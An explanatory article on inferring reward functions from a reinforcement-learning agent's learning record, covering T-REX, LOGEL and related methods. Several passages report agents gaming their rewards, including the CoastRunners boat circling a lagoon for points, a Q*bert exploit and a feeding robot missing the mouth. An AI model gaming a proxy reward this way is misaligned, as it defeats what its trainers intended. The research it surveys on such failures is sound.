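# Whose objective is recovered when reward is inferred from a reinforcement-learning agent's progress

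## Inferring a reward by watching an agent improve

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a number (the reward) that grades the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Most research on it deals with experts, agents that already act about as well as they can. A smaller line of work, dating from about 2019, deals with agents that are still learning. Researchers hope to watch an agent improve, infer the reward that drove the improvement, and use it to train a new agent that does better than the first ever did.

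### Reward, policy and return

At each step, an agent is in some state, meaning a complete description of its surroundings, and takes an action. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule that selects the action. A policy may always pick the same action in a given state, or it may give each available action some probability. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, such as one play of a video game from start to finish.

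The reward is a number attached to each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 at the third step contributes 8.1. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, reduces the problem of reinforcement learning to choosing the policy with the highest expected return, J(π). The expected return is an average over any randomness in the environment and the policy.

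In OpenAI's chapter, the agent perceives reward as a signal from the environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that computes its rewards internally by comparing its state with its own goal. Both descriptions are adequate for explaining the algorithms, but neither includes the person who chose and wrote the reward function. That person matters a good deal when someone else tries to infer the reward from outside.

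### From behaviour back to reward

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng offered three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they had two uses in mind. One was scientific, since reinforcement learning might model how humans and animals learn, and such a model needs a reward that nobody can observe directly. The other was practical, to obtain a reward function for training an agent to perform well in some domain.

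One reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the reward is, in Ng and Russell's words, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of cars merging at a freeway entry ramp, where recorded trajectories could be used to infer how a typical driver weighs safety against speed. A correct estimate of that trade-off would still apply on a ramp with a different shape, where copied steering and braking would be of little use.

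Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and proposed preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. That is a sensible way to break ties, though the behaviour itself gives no reason to think that the real reward has wide margins. In a later result, which the 2026 review also covers, Pieter Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from other cars. They showed that an apprentice can imitate an expert by matching the expert's discounted feature totals, although this does not determine the weights.

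This matters little for imitation, because two rewards that both recommend the expert's behaviour are equally good guides to it. But they may disagree about anything the expert never did, and an agent meant to go further than the expert will spend its time doing such things. Practical uses that go beyond copying therefore need much of what the scientific use needed, either the actual reward or something that ranks unfamiliar behaviour in the same order.

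Standard methods also look for a reward that makes the demonstrator appear close to optimal, so if the demonstrator was mediocre, an agent trained on that reward will be mediocre too. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw and propose an algorithm, T-REX, to avoid it.

### What progress adds to a performance

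*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduces the alternative with a story. Alice's grandfather tries to teach Alice and Bob a traditional board game, but he and Alice speak only Japanese and Bob speaks only French. Bob watches Alice practise against her grandfather, who is not an expert, until she can beat him, which does not take long. The question is whether Bob can work out the goal of the game from the way Alice's play changes, and then beat both of them.

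Bob sees a sequence of Alice's policies π₁, π₂, … π_N and assumes that each improves on the last, where π₂ improves on π₁ if and only if it has a higher return, J(π₂) > J(π₁). His task is to find the reward that best explains the sequence. Assuming improvement rules out the all-zero reward, a recurring problem when reward is inferred from an expert, because under that reward every policy has a return of zero and none can improve on another.

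A more general benefit of watching a learner is that it makes mistakes and corrects them, so, as Jacq and colleagues write, it shows what to avoid as well as what to do. If an expert always goes right at a fork in a maze, the observer cannot tell whether the left branch is deadly, slightly slower, or just as good. A learner might go left half the time at first, then one time in five, then hardly ever. The decline is evidence that going left scored worse, and an observer who knows how the learner updates its policy may be able to estimate by how much. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) make a related point about coverage, using the example of a driver learning a new circuit. The novice gets into many different situations, including dangerous ones, while the expert keeps to a narrow band of states. An observer who has watched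 only the expert doesn't know what to do outside that band.

Progress may also have a direction, which is the most attractive part of the idea. Suppose the novice's lap times fall as she brakes later into the corners, and the observer stops watching while she is still braking too early. A reward that captures what was improving, less time per lap, will favour braking later than she did on any recorded lap. An agent trained on it could then beat her best lap without being shown a better one. Jacq and colleagues made this their test of success. The observer should outperform a learner whose training stopped short of its maximum, whereas in standard inverse reinforcement learning the apprentice should match the expert.

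An observer who treats a learner as an expert will mistake its errors for preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries films from many genres before finding out that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system that assumed every choice was a considered one would misjudge this person's tastes for a while. To interpret the early choices correctly, the observer has to assume something about how the learner learns, and the papers differ in what they assume.

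These papers also differ in what the observer sees, though the observer never sees the reward. Jacq and colleagues first assume an observer who knows two successive policies exactly, then consider one who has samples of states and actions. Ramponi and colleagues start with full access to the learner's policy parameters and learning rates (how far each update moves the policy), then remove access to both. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the observer sees only trajectories but knows the learning rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer revise its estimate after each action within a single long episode.

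This problem can arise in practice. The applications on Jacq and colleagues' conference slides include watching a reinforcement-learning agent without seeing its reward, and watching someone train when the observer has limited access to the environment. Ramponi and colleagues add the case of several agents learning alongside one another, where each has to infer the others' goals before any of them has become good at achieving them, so that it can cooperate or compete.

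### Trainer, learner and observer

Bob's problem has three parties. The *learner* is the agent that improves by reinforcement learning. The *observer* watches the learner's behaviour over time and tries to infer an objective without seeing the learner's reward. The *trainer* is whoever chose the reward. The observer's evidence is the *learning record*, which contains the trajectories or policies that the learner produced during training, in chronological order.

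In the story, the grandfather is naturally the trainer, and a mistake of his can show why the trainer needs a separate entry. Suppose he misremembers a rule and praises Alice for a move that the real game forbids. Alice will get better at a game slightly different from the one he meant to teach, and Bob, if he is clever, will learn that same game.

There are at least three objectives that Bob might recover. The *intended goal* is what the trainer wanted the learner to achieve. The *training reward* is the signal the trainer actually supplied, and it is a *proxy* where it departs from the intended goal. The *learner's own aim* is the objective that best predicts what the learner does in new situations, a definition that makes no claim about an inner life. This third term is needed because people often say that a policy "is trying to maximize reward", using "policy" to mean the agent, as OpenAI's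 introductory chapter mentions. Updates during training do push the policy towards higher return, but the phrase tends to hide the separate question of whether the finished policy would still pursue that reward in unfamiliar situations.

The research papers do not use these three terms, and their own terms vary. Jacq and colleagues want to recover the environment's actual reward. Ramponi and colleagues write of the agent's intentions and interests, Brown and colleagues of a user's underlying intent, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues of preferences. In each case the mathematics treats one function as true, the one the learner or demonstrator is optimising. This causes no problem when the learner is a person finding out which films she likes, because she has no trainer and her preferences are the only objective to recover. But if the learner is a program with a reward that somebody wrote for it,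 "true" can only mean true to the training reward, unless the author adds an argument that the training reward and the intended goal agree.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish more reward functions than most authors do. Their model has the true reward R*, the learner's current estimate of R*, and the observer's estimate of R*. The observer's total error comes partly from misjudging the learner and partly from the learner's own errors about R*. The model has no fourth function for what a trainer might have meant by R*.

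### The boat that went in circles

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) shows how far a training reward can stray from an intended goal. OpenAI was training agents on computer games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

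The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone can reach by completing the course normally.

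That last detail rules out the explanation that the boat needed more training, because it was already doing very well by the reward it was trained on. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps along the way, meant to make the final goal easier to learn. It likewise observes that this reward changed the optimal policy to going in circles.

Suppose an observer on the shore cannot see the score, but watches the boat steer aimlessly at first, then race normally for some stretches, and finally end up in the lagoon. The observer sees the agent drop one behaviour for another, which is the sort of evidence that makes a learner more informative than an expert. The obvious conclusion is that hitting targets is worth more than finishing. That is true of the score but not of what OpenAI wanted, and the observer could not have discovered the difference by estimating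 the score more accurately.

The boat can also illustrate the learner's own aim, through a test that Clark and Amodei do not report. If the targets were moved from the lagoon to another part of the map, an agent whose behaviour the intended goal predicts would race for the finish, and one whose behaviour the score predicts would look for the targets. A third agent might keep circling in the empty lagoon because training had reinforced turning there, and neither the intended goal nor the score would predict that. All three agents could have left the same record before the targets were moved.

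People who watch a machine learn seem to infer different kinds of objectives, even when they can tell that it is improving and how fast. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) asked human observers about robots at three stages of learning in two tasks. The observers judged progress fairly well. They rated one robot as the faster learner early on and the other later, which matched the robots' actual curves of cumulative reward. When asked about goals, some described better execution of the task, such as pushing a box with the right force and angle. Some mentioned safety, in one case placing something safely across the table for a patient. Others thought the robot was trying to learn about its environment.

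The first question is whether an observer recovers the intended goal, the training reward, or the learner's own aim from a learning record. There are arguments for each answer, and the right one may depend on what the record contains.

The second question is what happens when somebody optimises the recovered reward past the best trajectory in the record, referred to here as *reward extrapolation*. Extrapolation is the reason for inferring a reward from progress, but the record provides no check on the new agent beyond that point. Clark and Amodei raised a version of this worry in 2016, while discussing remedies for the boat. They wrote that an agent might infer a common-sense reward from many racing games in which leaving the road carries a small penalty, and then wrongly conclude that leaving the road is not very important in a new setting where the stakes are higher. They also warned that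 a neural network used for such extrapolation could assign high reward to situations that correspond to no reasonable goal. Going beyond the novice driver's best lap meant braking later and getting round faster, but going beyond the boat's best run could mean circling more efficiently.

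## The view that progress reveals the intended goal

Brown and colleagues designed T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) to infer a reward from poor performances and then do better than any of them. They state the view that progress reveals the intended goal when they write that T-REX can "accurately extrapolate intention by simply watching a learner noisily improve". The argument for this view is good, at least when the performer is a person.

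### A good aim, badly executed

Suppose someone teaches a robot to wipe a table by guiding its arm, but the arm is heavy and awkward, and every attempt leaves a dirty patch somewhere. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats the attempts as nearly optimal, so it will tend to infer a reward that doesn't penalize dirty patches. But if the person ranks the attempts from worst to best, the cleaner tables will rank higher, so the ranking reflects the person's goal even though no attempt achieved it. Brown and colleagues describe learning this way as looking for a reward that explains the ranking, whereas older methods look for one that justifies the demonstrations. The person needs only a goal and some ability to tell better attempts from worse.

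Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) support the argument mathematically in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison between two trajectories rules out all the weights that would put them in the wrong order. They prove that a total ranking of policies leaves no more ambiguity about the weights than knowing the optimal policy does. If the comparisons were random, seven would be enough to rule out 99 per cent of the candidate weights. They acknowledge that real comparisons are not random. Twelve attempts by the same person will repeat much of the same information.

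Their method, D-REX, copies a demonstrator's policy and adds increasing amounts of noise to it, which produces a ranking without anyone having to supply one. The paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator if the inferred reward is accurate enough. Throughout, they assume that the demonstrator is trying, perhaps unsuccessfully, to optimise the true reward. That is a safe assumption about someone wiping a table, but applying it to a program that learns from a reward somebody else wrote means assuming most of what the observer wanted to find out.

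### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX starts with trajectories τ₁, τ₂, … τ_m, ranked from worst to best. It needs only the states, such as the images on the screen, not the actions. A neural network predicts a reward for each state, and the sum of these rewards along a trajectory is the trajectory's predicted return, R(τ).

Training adjusts the network until higher-ranked trajectories have higher predicted returns. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two predicted returns into a probability that τⱼ is the better trajectory:

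P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ) = exp R(τⱼ) / [exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)]

Training minimizes the sum of −log P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ) over all pairs in which τⱼ is ranked above τᵢ. If the network predicts a return of 3 for the higher-ranked trajectory and 1 for the lower-ranked one, the probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the two predictions are swapped, the probability is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13.

Twelve trajectories make only 66 pairs, which is very few for training a neural network on images. T-REX therefore cuts short snippets out of the trajectories and labels each pair of snippets according to the ranking of the trajectories they came from. Some of these labels will be wrong, since a good game can include stretches of bad play, but there are far more of them. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. They also required that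 the snippet from the better game never start earlier than the one from the worse game. This improved the results, and they suggest that one reason is that it encourages rewards that rise as the game goes on. The network therefore learns from the ranking and also from an assumption, built into the sampling, that later in a game is better.

In the last step, a new agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the network's output as its reward. Brown and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for this. In the Atari experiments, they first squashed the output to lie between 0 and 1. This makes every reward positive, so each extra step of play adds to the agent's total. That probably helped, because staying alive is useful in most Atari games. *TROFI* (2025), a method for learning from a fixed set of data, still uses their loss and trains on partial trajectories as they did.

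### Better than the best demonstration

Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the game score in eight Atari games and saved its policy at intervals to get demonstrations of varying quality. They recorded twelve full games from these checkpoints and ranked them by score. They hid the on-screen score and number of lives from the reward network because it might otherwise have learned to use them. In a second version, people ranked the same recordings. The table gives the new agents' scores, each averaged over 30 games for the best of three training runs.

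| Game | Best demonstration | New agent, games ranked by score | New agent, games ranked by people | People's agreement with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 79.6% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80.4% |
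| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 84.7% |

When the demonstrations were ranked by score, the new agent beat the best one in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. Of the two imitation methods, one scored below the average demonstration in every game, and the other scored above it only in Space Invaders.

Brown and colleagues also checked the learned rewards directly by comparing predicted and actual returns on games played much better than any demonstration. The two matched well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed all the aliens destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had destroyed all the aliens. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that a ranking of poor attempts can identify an outcome that none of them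 reached.

The other three games are harder to interpret. On Hero, where the player rescues people and blows up walls in a maze, the new agent scored nothing. T-REX had similar trouble with mazes when it learned from human novices. It beat the best novice at Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but did worse than the best novice at Ms Pacman and scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, both of which involve mazes. On Pong the agent beat the best demonstration but still lost by two points on average. The learned reward had overfitted to the demonstrations and favoured long, close games.

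T-REX's most striking score was 32,346 on Q\*bert, where the best demonstration scored 800, but the learned reward matched the real score poorly. Brown and colleagues found that the agent had learned a repeatable way to score points by getting Coily, an enemy that chases the player, to jump off the edge. None of the demonstrations contained this trick. The high score is therefore weak evidence that T-REX had recovered even the scoring system, let alone anybody's intention. The trick would please a trainer who wanted points, but it might not please one who wanted the agent to pursue the usual object of the game, which is to change the colour of all the cubes in a pyramid.

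### Ranking by time alone

The methods described so far use a person's judgement or the score to decide which attempts were better. *Time ranking* instead treats every later trajectory in the learning record as better than every earlier one. Brown and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots, called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, whose task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. They trained a PPO agent on the task's own reward, saved its policy after every five training steps, and recorded one trajectory from each checkpoint. They kept only the worst trajectories, in overlapping sets of increasing quality called stages. For HalfCheetah, these were the worst 9, 12 and 24. The table gives the distance the robots travelled.

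| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | New agent, ranking by true return | New agent, time ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Time ranking beat the best demonstration in seven cases out of eight and often did about as well as the true ranking, even though its assumption is crude. A separate test on Hopper helps to explain this. Brown and colleagues shuffled a correct ranking by swapping neighbouring trajectories, and found that T-REX could tolerate about 15 per cent of pairs being in the wrong order. The method can therefore still work if the learner sometimes gets worse during training.

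The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 57 for HalfCheetah's third stage, and the method failed completely on Ant's second stage. The new agents also received a hand-written penalty for straining their joints, although this penalty alone did not get them to walk. The extrapolation was fairly modest. HalfCheetah crawls before it learns to walk upright, and from the first-stage demonstrations the new agent learned to crawl faster. PPO with the real reward reached a distance of 199, nearly four times as far as the new agent.

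*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) suggests a reason for the good results on HalfCheetah. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input, so there is little about the intended goal to get wrong.

### What else changes with practice

In more complicated tasks, many features of a learner's behaviour change together as it improves, and a ranking may fit several of them equally well. Tien and colleagues trained reward networks on more than 52,000 comparisons, all labelled correctly according to the true reward. In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. The learned reward ranked 97.6 per cent of new pairs of trajectories correctly, yet an agent that optimised it fed the patient successfully only 60 per cent of the time, against 99 per cent for an agent with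 the true reward. The agent with the learned reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Almost all the training trajectories had approached the mouth from the front, so closeness to the back of the head had predicted the ranking nearly as well as closeness to the mouth.

In another task, where a robot arm has to reach a target, the learned reward was 96.6 per cent accurate, but the agent succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. It mostly spun its arm very fast. In both tasks, these agents also scored higher on the learned reward than agents trained on the true reward, so the problem was the learned reward, not the later training. Tien and colleagues made their demonstrations by adding noise to an expert policy. On the reaching task, they also tried using checkpoints from a learning agent, as T-REX does, but the results were no better.

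Two of the T-REX researchers found a similar problem in their own method. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of comparisons to produce many possible rewards instead of one, to see how much the rewards disagreed. They noticed that better players in Beam Rider also last longer, and wondered whether the learned rewards just rewarded survival. They tested a policy that does nothing. It scored zero, lasted 99,994 steps until the emulator stopped the game, and had a predicted return of 102.5. The best of four ordinary checkpoints, with a real score of 2,587, had a predicted return of 57.6.

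The do-nothing policy's predicted return did vary widely across the possible rewards, and its fifth percentile was −1,557, low enough to alert a careful observer. This check was less useful in Breakout, where a policy that never released the ball looked safer than the weakest checkpoint, and an excellent policy, scoring 401, looked the riskiest of all. The rewards also reflected more than survival. When a person played Beam Rider in four different ways for the same length of time, including one game spent flying about and shooting while trying not to hit anything, the predicted returns ranked the four games correctly.

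There are also theoretical reasons to expect trouble. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that methods like T-REX can retain a fixed amount of error on data for which their own method's error is arbitrarily small. Their method, however, needs a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, which a chronological list of trajectories does not provide. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider learners whose average shortfall per step vanishes over time. In general, an observer of such a learner can find out which action is best, but not how good the others are. If a learner chose the best action from the start and never tried another, its record would be equally consistent with a reward that makes all the actions equally good.

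A later result is more encouraging for the use of learning records. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) inferred rewards from comparisons of an agent's behaviour and then used them to train new agents from scratch. When the comparisons came mostly from good behaviour, the original HalfCheetah agents did better but the new ones did worse. McKinney and colleagues think the reward guided beginners poorly because it was learned from too little beginners' behaviour. A learning record that goes back to the start includes plenty of that behaviour.

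### Whose intention the experiments measured

These are all mistakes in recovering the reward that produced the ranking, and better data or a better method might correct them. If T-REX had recovered that reward perfectly in the experiments with PPO demonstrators, it would have recovered the training reward.

The main Atari experiments used the game score to train the demonstrator, rank the demonstrations, and evaluate the new agent. Ranking by time instead removes the score from the ranking step, but later checkpoints are still better because of the training reward. The robot experiments evaluated the new agent by distance travelled rather than by the training reward, but that reward was for moving forward fast, so the two measures are nearly the same. Success therefore meant that the new agent outperformed the demonstrator at roughly what the demonstrator's training had rewarded. The experiments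 did not measure any other goal the trainer might have had.

Training agents on a known reward is a reasonable way to test extrapolation, since researchers need something to check their results against, and they still do it. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), for example, trained agents on the true reward, listed their trajectories from latest to earliest, and ranked them with the same reward. But with this method, the "intention" in the results is another name for the training reward.

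Nobody seems to have tried T-REX on the boat in CoastRunners, but the network would probably learn to give a high reward to circling in the lagoon. The late trajectories, in which the boat circles, would rank above the earlier ones, in which it sometimes raced, whether the observer ranked them by time or by score. If the researchers graded the new agent by points, as in the Atari experiments, they would count this as another game in which T-REX had beaten the best demonstration.

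The argument from bad execution to good aim does not extend from the person wiping the table to the boat. The person wanted the table clean, made the attempts and ranked them, so the aim behind the ranking was bound to be the intended goal. The boat's missed targets were also errors of execution, and practice removed them. But its failure to finish the race was not an error by the standard of its reward, and practice made that failure worse. To infer from the points that the trainer wanted the boat to finish the race, an observer needs a further assumption about the trainer. Inverse reward design supplies one by treating a written reward only as evidence of what its author wanted.

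### When people supply the ranking

The best reply is that a person who ranks the trajectories can use knowledge that did not come from the training reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a person with a goal in mind for the task watches pairs of short clips of the agent and prefers the ones that come closer to that goal. If that person saw the boat and knew that it was supposed to finish the race, they would rank the lagoon trajectories last, however late in training those appeared.

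Brown and colleagues tried something close to this, and the fourth column of the Atari table shows the results. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, pairs of their PPO demonstrations with a short description of the game's goal, and asked which demonstration was better. They collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one. The new agents beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, which is good evidence that T-REX can work with ordinary people's judgements. The main text gives the accuracy of these rankings as between 63 and 88 per cent, but the appendix gives 58.6 per cent for Enduro, where the new agent scored almost nothing.

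But accuracy here means agreement with the game score. If a worker had marked down a high-scoring trick because it went against the point of the game, that would have counted as an error. Most of the disagreement probably was error, since some workers may have clicked at random. Still, the experiment could not show human judgement correcting a proxy, because it used the proxy as the right answer. The workers also could not have judged the Coily trick, because none of the videos showed it.

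The reply is right, but it shows that the intended goal comes from what the people judging the behaviour already know, not from the agent's progress. The learning record provides a useful range of behaviour for them to judge. An observer who has only the record and its dates does not have access to that knowledge.

Later work suggests that people can help most by judging what the new agent does. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues ranked one game from the excellent policy above all twelve original demonstrations, and one game from the policy that never released the ball below them. Adding these two games reversed the mistake. The predicted return of the policy that never released the ball fell from 41.2 to −5.0, and that of the excellent policy rose from 98.2 to 606.8. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct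 a proxy reward directly. Agents trained from scratch on the corrected rewards generally did well, but in a glucose-monitoring task they got worse when training went on much longer than it had during the repair.

T-REX may also misinterpret people's rankings. Its loss assumes that people compare the total reward in two clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's choices fit better with a model in which they compare regret. Regret is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two clips both have a total reward of −2, but the first has a regret of 4. The total-reward model predicts that people will be indifferent, whereas the regret model predicts that they will tend to prefer the second, as the researchers expect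 their readers to do. This counts against the idea that a ranking separates aim from execution. Someone who gives a novice credit for playing well from a bad position is judging the execution, but T-REX will treat that credit as evidence that the position was good.

Some researchers have returned to methods without a human judge. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) describes a way to label pairs of clips automatically, according to how many of the subgoals in a demonstration the agent has reached in the right order. The demonstration therefore defines progress, which here means progress through a task rather than over the course of training. The labels can still reflect the intended goal, provided that whoever gave the demonstration was pursuing it.

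## The view that progress reveals only the trainer's reward

T-REX uses little more than the order of the trajectories. An observer who also knows how the learner updates its policy can use the size and direction of each update, which under the right assumptions is enough to recover the training reward almost exactly. This precision is the main argument for a second view, that a learning record reveals the trainer's reward but nothing about what the trainer wanted.

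### The reward behind a single improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus is αH, where H is the policy's entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and α is the weight given to it. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include such a bonus to keep the agent exploring.

Suppose the learner's current policy is π₁. Let Q(s, a) be the total it can expect, bonuses included, if it takes action a in state s and follows π₁ afterwards. The assumed update, a "soft policy improvement", makes each action's new probability proportional to an exponential of its Q-value:

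π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Taking logarithms, α ln π₂(a|s) equals Q(s, a) minus a quantity that is the same for every action in that state. The new policy's probabilities therefore give the observer the Q-values, up to that quantity. A Q-value combines the immediate reward with everything that follows. The observer can remove the later part if it knows both policies and how the environment responds to actions, which leaves

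r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))]

Here s′ is the next state, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy changed there.

In a one-move game with α = 1, if the learner chooses left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12 after the update, the reward for left must be about 2 higher than the reward for right, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. The observer can't tell whether the rewards are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100.

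The recovered reward is more ambiguous in longer games. It equals the real one plus f(s) − γE[f(s′)], where f is an unknown function of the state, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. When the discounted rewards are summed along a trajectory, the added terms cancel on average except for f at the starting state, which the learner cannot influence, so both rewards have the same optimal policy. Jacq and colleagues warn that the optimal policies may differ if the environment starts responding differently to actions. If the real reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, only a constant remains unknown.

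In a small grid world test of the formula, the learner's first policy was random and scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised the score to 0.72. From these two policies, without seeing good play, the observer recovered a reward whose optimal policy scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

The observer did less well when it had only 1,000 sampled moves from each policy. It also assumed that α was 0.7 when the true value was 0.3, and that every learner made soft improvements, when some used other algorithms. It still beat three of the four kinds of learner on average, but scored slightly below the fourth, which used Q-learning (3.65 against 3.99). For a learner that does make soft improvements, the wrong α rescales the inferred reward without changing the order of its values, because α multiplies the whole formula.

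On simulated robots, Jacq and colleagues scaled the scores so that the learner's first observed policy got 0 and its last got 1. The observer's agents reached 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. Hopper often falls over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer mistook lying on the ground for something rewarding. The three successes are also partly due to imitation, because the reward network began by copying the learner's last trajectory and the new agent began as a copy of its last policy.

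### From parameter changes to reward weights

Ramponi and colleagues' method, LOGEL (Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner), assumes that the learner moves its policy parameters in the direction that raises its return fastest. The learner does not have to improve at every step; it may sometimes overshoot and get worse.

The method starts from a reward that is a weighted sum of q features, R(s, a) = ω·φ(s, a), where ω contains the weights. Let ψ(θ) be the discounted total of each feature that a policy with parameters θ can expect to collect. The expected return is the same weighted sum of these totals:

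J(θ) = ω·ψ(θ)

When the learner adjusts its parameters, the totals change but the weights do not. Write D for the Jacobian of ψ, a table showing how much each feature total changes with each parameter. The gradient of the return is then Dω. With learning rate η, the learner's update at step t is

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = ηₜDₜω

The observer knows or can estimate everything in this equation except ω. Writing Δₜ for the parameter change on the left, it looks for the weights that minimise the total squared mismatch, Σ‖Δₜ − ηₜDₜω‖². This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

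ω̂ = (Σ ηₜ²DₜᵀDₜ)⁻¹ (Σ ηₜDₜᵀΔₜ)

If the learner followed the rule exactly, then Δₜ = ηₜDₜω. Substituting this into the second bracket gives the first sum multiplied by ω, so the sums cancel and ω̂ = ω.

The inverse exists only if no combination of features has a total that was insensitive to every parameter at every observed step. Ramponi and colleagues state a slightly stronger condition, that Σ ηₜDₜ has full rank. A feature that has the same value at every step fails this test if all episodes have the same length, because its total is the same under every policy.

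In practice the observer has to estimate the Jacobians from trajectories. With n trajectories per policy, m updates and d parameters, Ramponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ω − ω̂‖ ≤ O( (M/c) · √(dq log(2/δ) / 2n) · (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq)) )

M is a limit on the size of the Jacobians, δ is part of the allowed probability of failure, and c is small when the data barely separate some of the features. Watching more updates shrinks only the term containing m. The rest of the error shrinks only with more trajectories from each policy, so watching more updates cannot fully make up for poor gradient estimates.

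An observer that sees only trajectories first fits a policy to each batch of behaviour, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and estimating the weights. It can recover the weights only relative to one another, because doubling all the weights and halving all the learning rates would predict the same updates.

### How well the method works

In a grid world with five kinds of terrain, LOGEL recovered the reward weights from a single update when it had enough trajectories, or from several updates when it had few. It also worked on learners that did not follow the gradient, including one using Q-learning. Jacq and colleagues' method failed to recover the gradient-based learner's reward weights.

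The robot experiments are less convincing. LOGEL found useful rewards for both Hopper and Reacher, while T-REX with time ranking did worse on Hopper and failed on Reacher. But LOGEL's features for Hopper were the distance moved and the size of the action, which make up most of the true reward. One conference reviewer of the paper by Ramponi and colleagues objected that the rival method was not given such informative features. Another pointed out that high returns on these tasks do not show that the recovered weights are correct.

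A preliminary driving experiment does compare the recovered weights with the real ones. After ten updates of a simulated car, LOGEL gave crashes a weight of 0.942 and time 0.040, while the real weights were 0.998 and 0.002. Crashes dominate both rewards, and Ramponi and colleagues call the weights quite similar. But the ratio of the crash weight to the time weight is about 24 in the recovered reward and nearly 600 in the real one, so a car trained on the recovered reward would take far more risk to save a second.

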